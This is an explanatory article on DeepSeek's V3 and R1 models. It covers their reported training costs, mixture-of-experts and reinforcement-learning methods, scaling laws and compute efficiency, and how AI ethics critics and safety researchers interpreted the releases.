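# How DeepSeek's efficient models changed arguments about scale and AI risk

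## The DeepSeek releases and the two views of scale they tested

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, which was built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both models came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, while American companies were spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on their leading models. It also let anyone download V3 and R1 for free. A week after R1 came out, the American chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

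DeepSeek's releases reopened an argument about scale, meaning how much AI improves because companies train bigger models on more data with more computing power. One side, here called the ethics critics, sees scale mainly as a source of present harms, such as concentrated power, energy use and undocumented training data. Many of these critics took the releases as evidence that the industry had oversold scale. Safety researchers worry mainly about severe risks from increasingly capable general AI, and most of them regard scale as a main driver of that capability. Many of them took the releases as evidence that dangerous capabilities would spread sooner. Both interpretations rest on views about the effects of scale that predate DeepSeek.

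### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with long experience running large AI systems for trading. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) dates the spin-off to May 2023 and notes that AI researchers had thought well of the company's papers for at least a year before the public heard of it.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its design, a mixture of experts, splits much of the network into many small sub-networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Nearly all of the chip time went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous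 amount of text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the chat version of V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time). V3 scored highest on mathematics among models that answer without long reasoning. It scored slightly below Claude on software engineering, and below both Claude and GPT-4o on factual questions in English.

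R1 is a reasoning model: before it answers, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in September 2024 with o1 and had published little about the method. DeepSeek got there by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The procedure is simple enough to follow step by step. DeepSeek took the pre-trained V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. Fixed rules scored them, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning inside the required markers. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

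advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes the model more likely to answer in ways that had a positive advantage and less likely to answer in ways that had a negative one. Suppose the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek did not give the model any worked solutions to imitate during this stage.

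The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on R1, reports that this training raised the experimental model R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work and started over more often. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, ordinary training on good answers and a further round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ball judged that R1 matched or came close to o1 on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming. He also counted it as the first model to do so publicly, ahead of Anthropic, Google and Meta.

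DeepSeek released both as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but it did not release the training data. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and malicious users can remove the safeguards. Ball accepted that risk in January 2025 because he thought neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, but he expected the balance to change as models improved. People could also use R1 through DeepSeek's own service, where the full model cost about 27 times less than o1. DeepSeek also released smaller versions that could run on ordinary laptops.

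### The market reaction

By 26 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, just ahead of ChatGPT. On Monday 27 January technology shares fell broadly, and Nvidia's dropped 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, called this the largest one-day loss by any company in the history of the US stock market. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

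If about two thousand second-best chips are enough for a nearly frontier model, the world may be expected to buy fewer chips, so it makes sense that investors sold Nvidia shares. The timing is a little odd, though, because V3's cost figure had been public for about a month. R1, its price and the app's sudden popularity were new in late January. The fall in the share price therefore shows what investors came to fear once everyone was paying attention, but it is weak evidence of whether they were right. Commentators that week asked whether large-scale compute had stopped mattering, whether export controls had failed and whether America had lost its lead, and Ball answered no to all three.

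### Training compute and scaling laws

Both theories of scale rely on a few quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for estimating it. Running one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. Training on D tokens therefore costs roughly

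C ≈ 6 × N × D

For V3, N is the 37 billion parameters used for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as much. DeepSeek also reduced chip time without changing the FLOP count, for instance by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

A scaling law is an empirical pattern in which a model's error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured error as the loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. The loss fell as a power law in each of the three quantities. Architecture mattered little. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the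 loss by only a few percent.

The exponents are small. Doubling the parameters, with plenty of data, multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent is about −0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Critics of scaling can cite that last figure, and Kaplan and colleagues write of diminishing returns. The regularity of the trend, which held over more than six orders of magnitude without a visible bend, supports the view that scaling works.

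The curve measures loss, which is not the same as capability. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that smooth improvements in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, and they left it to further research whether lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. They also expected their equations to fail at some point, which they put near 10⁴ petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), or roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. V3's training run used a few times that central estimate. The 2020 measurements alone are therefore not enough to determine how much models gain from scale at V3's size or beyond.

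Training methods also improve, which raises compute efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces. If better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a quarter of the operations, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. In these terms, the dispute over DeepSeek is about what happens when efficiency rises quickly.

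### Scale as a source of harm

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of the ethics critics' case. It compares a language model to a parrot that strings words together by statistical pattern, with no access to meaning. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, had kept improving with larger size and more data, and they do not predict that scaling will stop working. They question whether the gains justify the burdens they impose, and who bears those burdens.

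Bender and colleagues begin their environmental argument with an earlier estimate by Strubell and colleagues. Training one large Transformer, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. In machine translation, an improvement of 0.1 points on the standard quality score cost $150,000 in computing. Most of the people harmed by the climate effects do not get the benefits. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives or flood victims in Sudan to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

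Bender and colleagues argue that a large dataset is not necessarily a diverse one. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Cleaning the data can make it even less diverse. The developers of one very large web dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual terms, which probably reduced the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. A dataset can also grow so large that nobody can document it afterwards, a problem the paper calls documentation debt. Bender and colleagues recommend budgeting for documentation in advance and collecting only as much data as that budget covers. It would be hard to follow this rule with a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, however cheap the training.

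The paper also argues that the race for benchmark scores draws research effort away from methods that deal with meaning. This part of the paper is the most contested and the least relevant to DeepSeek, since a model could lack understanding in the paper's sense and still be cheap, popular or dangerous.

In September 2024, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker set out the economic side of the case in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They attacked two assumptions: that better performance comes from greater scale, and that all interesting problems need large models. They argued that acting on these assumptions has three consequences. Demand for compute grows faster than performance, which is unsustainable. Researchers concentrate on problems that suit large models and neglect others, for example in health and education. Power over AI becomes concentrated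 in the few companies that can pay. TechTalks' *The (not so) hidden costs of AI’s “Bigger is Better” paradigm*, an article from October 2024, quotes them as arguing "not that scale isn’t useful, in some cases". The moderate form of the claim, which accepts that scale is sometimes useful, therefore predates V3.

In a March 2025 revision of their paper, Varoquaux and colleagues support this with examples. Booking.com found that, past a certain point, more accurate models brought it no more value. General-purpose models use more energy per query than models built for a single task. Start-ups pay as much as 80 to 90% of their early funding to cloud providers, which gives those providers a strong incentive to keep size as the standard of quality. Varoquaux and colleagues presented the paper in 2025 at FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability where Bender and colleagues had presented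 theirs.

The revised text also has a passage on efficiency that conflicts with how many people interpreted DeepSeek. When a general-purpose technology becomes more efficient, its price falls, demand grows, and total use of resources can rise. Economists call this the Jevons paradox or the rebound effect. The passage's example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current era of AI, which showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Later models used far more graphics chips, and training did not become cheap and accessible. The revised paper already mentions V3, so the passage does not count as a forecast made without knowledge of that model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which appeared in the same month, says both that bigger is not better and that cheaper AI will mean more use of AI. These claims are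 compatible because an industry can choose to buy more compute even when each task needs less.

Much of the critics' case is a judgement about value, which the scaling laws cannot refute. *Green AI* (2019), an early plea for efficiency by Roy Schwartz and colleagues, granted that spending more on bigger models still improved results, though at a falling rate. Kaplan and colleagues measured the same falling rate about six months later. The critics' empirical claims are narrower: that most useful work does not need the largest models, and that a few rich companies will control the field as long as size remains the goal.

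### Scale as the engine of capability

The safety side took its theory of scale from people who weren't writing about safety. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as advice to researchers. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that building human knowledge into a system helps in the short run, but the price of computation keeps falling exponentially. In slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it perform better.

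Kaplan and colleagues gave this view numbers. Their paper is about prediction error and does not discuss danger either, but the people around it connect it to safety research. Dario Amodei, a co-author, went on to co-found Anthropic. The acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Chris Olah, all of whom are known for work on AI safety or on forecasting advanced AI. Put in order, the argument that safety researchers built on these texts runs roughly as follows:

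1. A model's error falls predictably as compute, data and parameters grow.
2. Lower error brings new abilities, some of which nobody can read off the curve in advance.
3. Compute and efficiency will both keep growing, and general methods will turn the growth into capability.
4. A sufficiently capable general system could do severe harm, because someone misuses it or because its developers fail to control it.

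The evidence for these steps varies widely in strength. The regularity in the error is a measurement, solid within its range. Kaplan and colleagues offered the step from error to abilities as a possibility. Continued growth is an extrapolation, and critics from outside the ethics camp had attacked it too. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) objects that Moore's law (the long-running fall in the cost of computing) stopped working about a decade earlier, so nobody will be able to afford better models if "brutal scaling" is the only way to get them. The step to severe harm appears in neither founding text and needs its own arguments.

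If one accepts all four steps, a rise in efficiency looks very different than it does to the ethics critics. More actors can now afford a given capability (the access effect), and the largest spenders can reach a higher capability with the same resources (the performance effect). A cheap model that nearly matches the frontier is then bad news on both counts, because more people can get today's abilities and the richest companies can learn from it how to go further.

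DeepSeek's clever engineering is hard to read as a refutation of Sutton, though some readers took it as a case of ideas beating brute force. Sutton argued against building human knowledge about the task into the system, whereas DeepSeek's engineers mostly worked on getting more useful computation out of a limited number of chips. In training R1-Zero, they came fairly close to what his essay recommends by deliberately leaving out human-written solutions, because they suspected that copying human reasoning would hold the model back.

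### People in neither camp

Views differ within each camp. Bender and colleagues deny that language models understand anything, while the argument of Varoquaux and colleagues doesn't depend on whether they do. Safety researchers disagree about open weights and about whether American companies should race ahead or slow down.

Several prominent participants in the DeepSeek debate belong to neither side. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that training compute is a poor measure of how risky a model is. This is a technical objection to one policy and has little bearing on whether scale is good or bad overall. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has held for years that scaling language models will not produce reliable intelligence. He can agree, for his own reasons, with the ethics critics that the industry oversold scale and with the safety researchers that AI needs regulation.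 Investors wanted to know who would earn money. Chip makers had a clear financial interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was among those who said after DeepSeek that export controls had failed, and his company was losing its Chinese market because of those controls.

### Five claims that can be checked

Five narrow claims can be tested, unlike the vague slogans of early 2025 that scale had been oversold or that danger would now spread. Each claim fits the theories differently from how people used it in arguments at the time.

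1. *Small models can replace large ones.* This follows from the critics' argument that most interesting problems do not need scale. V3 is a poor example of it. With 671 billion parameters it is nearly four times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and DeepSeek's own report speaks of scaling up. V3 was cheap to train, which is different from being small. Good evidence would be small models that do the work people actually want done, preferably without a large model having helped to make them. Bender and colleagues had already pointed out in 2021 that compressed models such as DistilBERT, a reduced copy of a Google model, still depended on large amounts of data and processing.

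2. *Cheaper training will reduce spending on compute.* Investors acted on this on 27 January 2025. Neither camp's own texts support it: Varoquaux and colleagues warn of the rebound effect, and on the scaling view a developer who gets more for each dollar has a reason to spend more dollars. The test is what companies spent on chips and data centres afterwards.

3. *Followers will stay close behind.* On the safety researchers' theory, any fixed level of capability gets cheaper with time, so followers reach it. The leaders meanwhile apply the same improvements on more chips and move on, so the theory does not say how large the distance will be. The critics' account of concentrated power points towards a wide gap, since companies without compute ought to drop out. Behind this is the question of whether scale is a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from matching a company. The measure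 to watch is the capability lag: how many months ago the frontier first reached the level that a follower has now.

4. *Compute limits can restrain dangerous AI.* This is the premise of compute governance, the idea of overseeing or limiting AI through the chips and computing power it needs, whether by export controls or by legal duties that begin above a set amount of training compute. It holds only if dangerous capability really takes more compute than the limit allows, and goes on taking more as methods improve. A clearly dangerous model trained below a legal threshold, or on chips that the controls had left available, would count heavily against it.

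5. *Dangerous capability will reach many actors soon after the frontier.* For this to happen, frontier models must first have a dangerous capability, followers must then match that particular capability and not only the general benchmarks, and someone must make it available without safeguards that hold. R1 showed how quickly general reasoning ability could spread, about four months after o1. If Ball was right that neither model was yet capable of anything truly dangerous, it could not show how quickly the dangerous kind would. The faster that spread turns out to be, the less a limit on training compute can achieve, because people who can download a finished model do not need to train one. Safety researchers who believe in both rapid spread and compute limits are therefore committed to a modest view of the limits, on which they delay dangerous capability and do not prevent it.

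## What the $5.6 million training figure measures

The training cost of a model is the price of the computing that went into making it. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers only part of that for V3, and many people who cited it in early 2025 compared it with sums that covered far more. The debate mixed up four amounts:

- *The final training run*: the computation that produced the parameters of the released model.
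- *Experiments*: tests of ideas on small models, failed runs, generated training data and models that the company never released.
- *Hardware*: the chips and servers a company has bought, which it uses for many projects over several years.
- *Total spending*: everything the company pays for in a year, including salaries, electricity and the computing that serves its users.

The $5.6 million is an estimate for V3's final training run alone.

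### V3's cost table

DeepSeek counted the cost in chip-hours, meaning one H800 chip running for one hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this breakdown:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

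Context extension is extra training that lets the model take in longer texts, here up to 128,000 tokens. Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days.

The number of chip hours is more certain than their dollar cost. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, but it says it owns the cluster, so it probably never paid that rent. Analysts at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for such chips. At those prices, V3's chip hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

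DeepSeek wrote that the total covers only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much that part contributes.) The same report describes some of the excluded work. To test whether low-precision arithmetic would harm training, DeepSeek trained models of two smaller sizes on about a trillion tokens and compared them with versions trained at higher precision. V3's post-training also used reasoning examples from an early member of the R1 series. The 5,000 hours in the table can't include training that model, since the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero later took about 20 times as many.

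### How DeepSeek saved chip time

The chip-hours of a training run depend on three things:

chip-hours = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. A developer can save chip time by performing fewer operations, using faster arithmetic or raising utilization, and DeepSeek worked on all three.

The mixture of experts reduced the operations. In 58 of V3's layers the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. With 37 billion parameters in use at a time, the usual rule gives

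6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In designs like this, if the router favours a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's routing score. After each training step, it lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output gets.

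Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers is in theory twice as fast as with the usual 16-bit numbers. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so a single extreme value can make all the numbers that share its scale less accurate. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, regularly moved running totals into 32-bit form, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In its tests, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

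Keeping the chips busy was harder. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's intermediate results have to travel to eight experts and back in layer after layer, and the H800 has slower connections between chips than the H100. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* roughly estimates that the outward trip in the forward pass alone would have taken more than 11 days over the cluster's slower network. With the return trip and the backward pass included, communication could have taken longer than the entire 55-day run. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four of its eight-chip machines. It also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute on one piece of work while it sends and receives data for another.

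DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention mostly saves money after training. While writing an answer, a language model keeps a record of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again, and in long conversations this record takes up a lot of memory. V3 stores a compressed version. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the reduction at about 93%. This saving helps explain why DeepSeek could charge so little for answers, but explains much less of the $5.6 million training figure.

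### Whether the figure is believable

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost. Outsiders can't audit the run, but they can check whether the reported numbers are consistent. Epoch AI divided the training compute, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the most that 2,048 chips could do in 55 days and got a utilization of about 23%. That rate is mediocre, so the reported hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design, and Epoch's analyst wrote that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive.

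*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) applies general formulas for language models to V3's dimensions. The formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Press estimates a cost of $2.9 million rather than $5.6 million because he assumes cheaper chips, at $10,000 a year or about $1.14 an hour. He concludes that V3 is consistent with the scaling laws and sits at an especially favourable point within them.

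Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded model, but these checks also depend on the number of training tokens, for which DeepSeek is the only source. If the company had understated tokens and hours in the same proportion, the figures would still agree. There is no evidence that it did, and 14.8 trillion tokens is a normal amount for a model of this kind, so the reported hours are quite credible.

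### Llama 3.1 and GPT-4

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading large open-weight model of mid-2024, is the best comparison because Meta published its chip-hours. The programmer Simon Willison picked out the contrast as soon as V3 appeared. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, noted that Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours on 15 trillion tokens, 11 times V3's total. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so the rule of thumb gives

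6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is also 11 times V3's figure. That the two ratios agree tells us something about where the saving came from. Each company got roughly 330 trillion useful operations per second out of each chip, so DeepSeek had no advantage in speed. Compared with Llama, almost the whole saving came from needing fewer operations. The 8-bit arithmetic and the clever scheduling let DeepSeek run an awkward design, on chips with slow connections, about as fast as Meta ran a simple one.

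At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, compared with $5.6 million for V3. V3 was also the better model. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's compute and scored well below it.

The same calculation can't be done for GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the compute used to train it. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* points out that American companies have never disclosed their actual training costs. The hundreds of millions of dollars their chief executives mention probably include hardware, staff and research. Any exact ratio between V3's cost and GPT-4's is therefore a guess. GPT-4 also came out 21 months earlier, so part of any difference reflects the falling cost of reaching a given level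 of capability.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model, but published one later in 2025 in the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper lists 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000. Training used 512 H800 chips and took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1.

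The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1 covers only adding reasoning to the existing V3 model. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters report, compared that sum with the much higher figures for American rivals. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that the much larger cost of V3 is additional. With V3's pre-training and context extension included, the final runs behind R1 cost about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also mentions preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but gives no cost for them.

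The low figure surprised some specialists. In January, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, assuming that DeepSeek used 1,024 problems per training step with 64 attempts at each. The later paper reports 32 problems and 16 attempts. Epoch AI had named these numbers as its largest uncertainty, but its estimate was still within a factor of four, probably because the chips ran much less efficiently than it had assumed. Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek deliberately left the compute out of the first R1 paper because the number would have revealed more chips than the company admitted to having. They thought generating the training examples must have taken a great deal of computing. If the later table is accurate, it took 5,000 chip-hours, which would cost $10,000 to rent.

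The $5.6 million figure does not include the cost of the research that led to the training recipe. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites an estimate by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that developing R1, once V3 existed, cost a few million dollars, possibly as much as $10 million.

### Experiments, hardware and total spending

In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute of the final run. At the same rental price, those experiments would add $11 million to $22 million. He based this guess on common practice, in which laboratories test ideas in thousands of small runs so that they rarely have to take risks with large ones. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was satisfied with the method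 for its model Tülu 3.

Better evidence came a year later from two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research computing when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6%, about $500 million out of $5 billion, but both amounts are outside estimates. The shares have wide margins of error. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million, and without that model it falls to about 12%.

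If V3's final run made up a similar share of the computing behind the model, the total cost would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, because the shares cover all the models a company released in a year, and DeepSeek may have been unusually thrifty or wasteful. The range fits reasonably well with Lambert's guess.

The hardware costs even more. At Lambert's market price of $30,000 for an H100, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster alone would cost about $61 million. Nobody doubts that DeepSeek had access to more chips. Patel and colleagues believed that it shared around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from. By their estimate, about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, and there were orders for many more of the weaker H20. They estimated that the total investment in servers was about $1.6 billion and that operating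 them cost $944 million. They were more confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

These numbers are one analysis firm's estimates, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, but they soon circulated as facts. Other writers who mention 50,000 chips, including Lambert, mostly got the number from the same firm or from press reports, so their agreement is little further evidence. Early versions of the claim also described the mixture of chips as 50,000 H100s, which Second Thoughts called unsubstantiated at the time. Lambert cites another estimate of DeepSeek's chips that is less than half as high.

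Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are the weakest. In Interconnects, Lambert put a year of operations at closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, based mainly on the likely size of the computing bill and the 139 technical authors on the V3 report. He admitted that he knew little about business costs in China.

### Comparing like with like

The most popular claim of January 2025 was that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models V3 had nearly matched, cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that no larger or more expensive model had played a part in its training. He gave no exact number, and he had reasons to make DeepSeek's cost advantage look small, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter chip controls. But his statement fits what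 Llama's chip-hours imply, and it means that "billions" was too high by a factor of about a hundred for the final run of a single model.

| Quantity | DeepSeek | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.6 million (V3) | A few tens of millions (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per Amodei); about $62 million (Llama 3.1 405B at $2 an hour) |
| Research computing | Perhaps $25–58 million behind V3 | About $5 billion in 2024 (OpenAI, per Denain and Wu) |
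| Hardware | Above $500 million, perhaps $1.6 billion (per Patel and colleagues) | Two to three times as many chips at the major companies (a guess by Amodei) |
| Total spending in a year | Around $500 million (per Interconnects) | Approaching or above $10 billion on AI models (per Interconnects) |

The popular claim took DeepSeek's number from the top row and the American number from one of the rows below. Other comparisons of the time have the same flaw. An anonymous post, supposedly by a Meta employee, complained that every "leader" in Meta's AI division earned more than it had cost to train V3. That compares a salary with the cost of chip time and ignores what DeepSeek paid its own staff. Willison's remark that one could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million is correct for the final run, but a newcomer would have to spend far more to enter the field.

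Some of DeepSeek's critics, including Patel and colleagues, wrongly rejected the $6 million figure itself. Patel and colleagues compared it to presenting one item on a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. That criticism fits much of the press coverage, but DeepSeek had stated what the figure excluded. Having $1.6 billion of servers also doesn't show that V3 cost more than DeepSeek reported, because a company can own many chips and use only a few of them for one run. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, V3's final training would have used well under 1% of their capacity for a year.

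V3's efficiency is still impressive after this correction. Its final run took about an eleventh of the chip time of Llama 3.1 405B, for a stronger model, and probably cost several times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Whether that saving exceeded the normal yearly improvement is a separate question. There is also still a gap in the companies' total spending. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 alone cost about three times the highest estimate here of DeepSeek's total investment in servers. That makes it hard to accept, in OpenAI's case, Amodei's statement that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. Other Chinese developers are further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

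For the ethics critics, the $5.6 million figure is therefore weak evidence that frontier AI had become inexpensive. It also understates the environmental burden, since experiments use electricity too. The low cost of the final run matters more to safety researchers, because a company that copies a proven method can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data, expecting followers to use a larger share of their research computing for final runs than OpenAI did. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not, so with data from three companies the size of the saving remains unknown.

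## Whether efficiency replaces scale or adds to it

V3's final training run took about an eleventh of the computation that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Some people took savings like this to mean that AI companies had never needed so much computing power, while others thought the companies could now get far more out of it. Which view is right depends on how fast efficiency was already rising before DeepSeek, and on whether efficient methods help small budgets as much as large ones.

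### Effective compute

Effective compute puts better methods and more chips on one scale:

effective compute = efficiency gain since a reference date × physical training compute

If methods have become four times as efficient since 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP now counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms. A developer can also take the gain as a lower bill. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and chip prices stay the same, then

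cost after t years = original cost / gᵗ

With g = 4, a training run that cost $100 million costs about $6 million ($100 million / 4²) two years later. A developer could instead keep spending $100 million and get a model that would have cost $1.6 billion with the old methods. Most of the dispute over DeepSeek is about which of these companies will do.

### Whether V3 was ahead of trend

Amodei argued that anyone who knew the industry should have expected a model like V3. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so by January 2025 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much as Sonnet had. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. Together the two factors make about eight, so a V3 that cost an eighth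 as much as American models from a year earlier would have been "on trend". He suspected that the real saving was smaller.

His own dates also make the expected saving a little smaller. He put Sonnet's training 9 to 12 months before his essay and V3's in November and December, so the two runs were 7 to 10 months apart. At a fourfold saving per year, the expected saving over that gap is a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or roughly 4.5 to 6 with the allowance for quality.

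Just Security reached a similar view by starting from GPT-4. It assumed that better algorithms halve training costs every eight months and that better hardware lowers them further, and it estimated that a final run for a GPT-4-level model should cost about $3 million in early 2025. The article doesn't include the calculation. Halving every eight months would cut costs by a factor of about six over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, so the estimate implies that GPT-4's run would have cost about $18 million at 2025 chip prices. Outsiders can't check that figure. V3 cost nearly twice the $3 million estimate, but it was also better than the original GPT-4.

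Both calculations depend on the assumed rate of progress. The eight-month halving matches the central estimate of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an Epoch AI study of models from 2012 to 2023. Amodei's figure of four times a year is a guess. In 2020, his former team at OpenAI had estimated 1.68 times a year, but he thought progress had sped up since then.

### Later measurements

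One way to measure the rate of efficiency gains is to choose a level of capability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. With few models, this method can give badly wrong estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models, a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, in a year.

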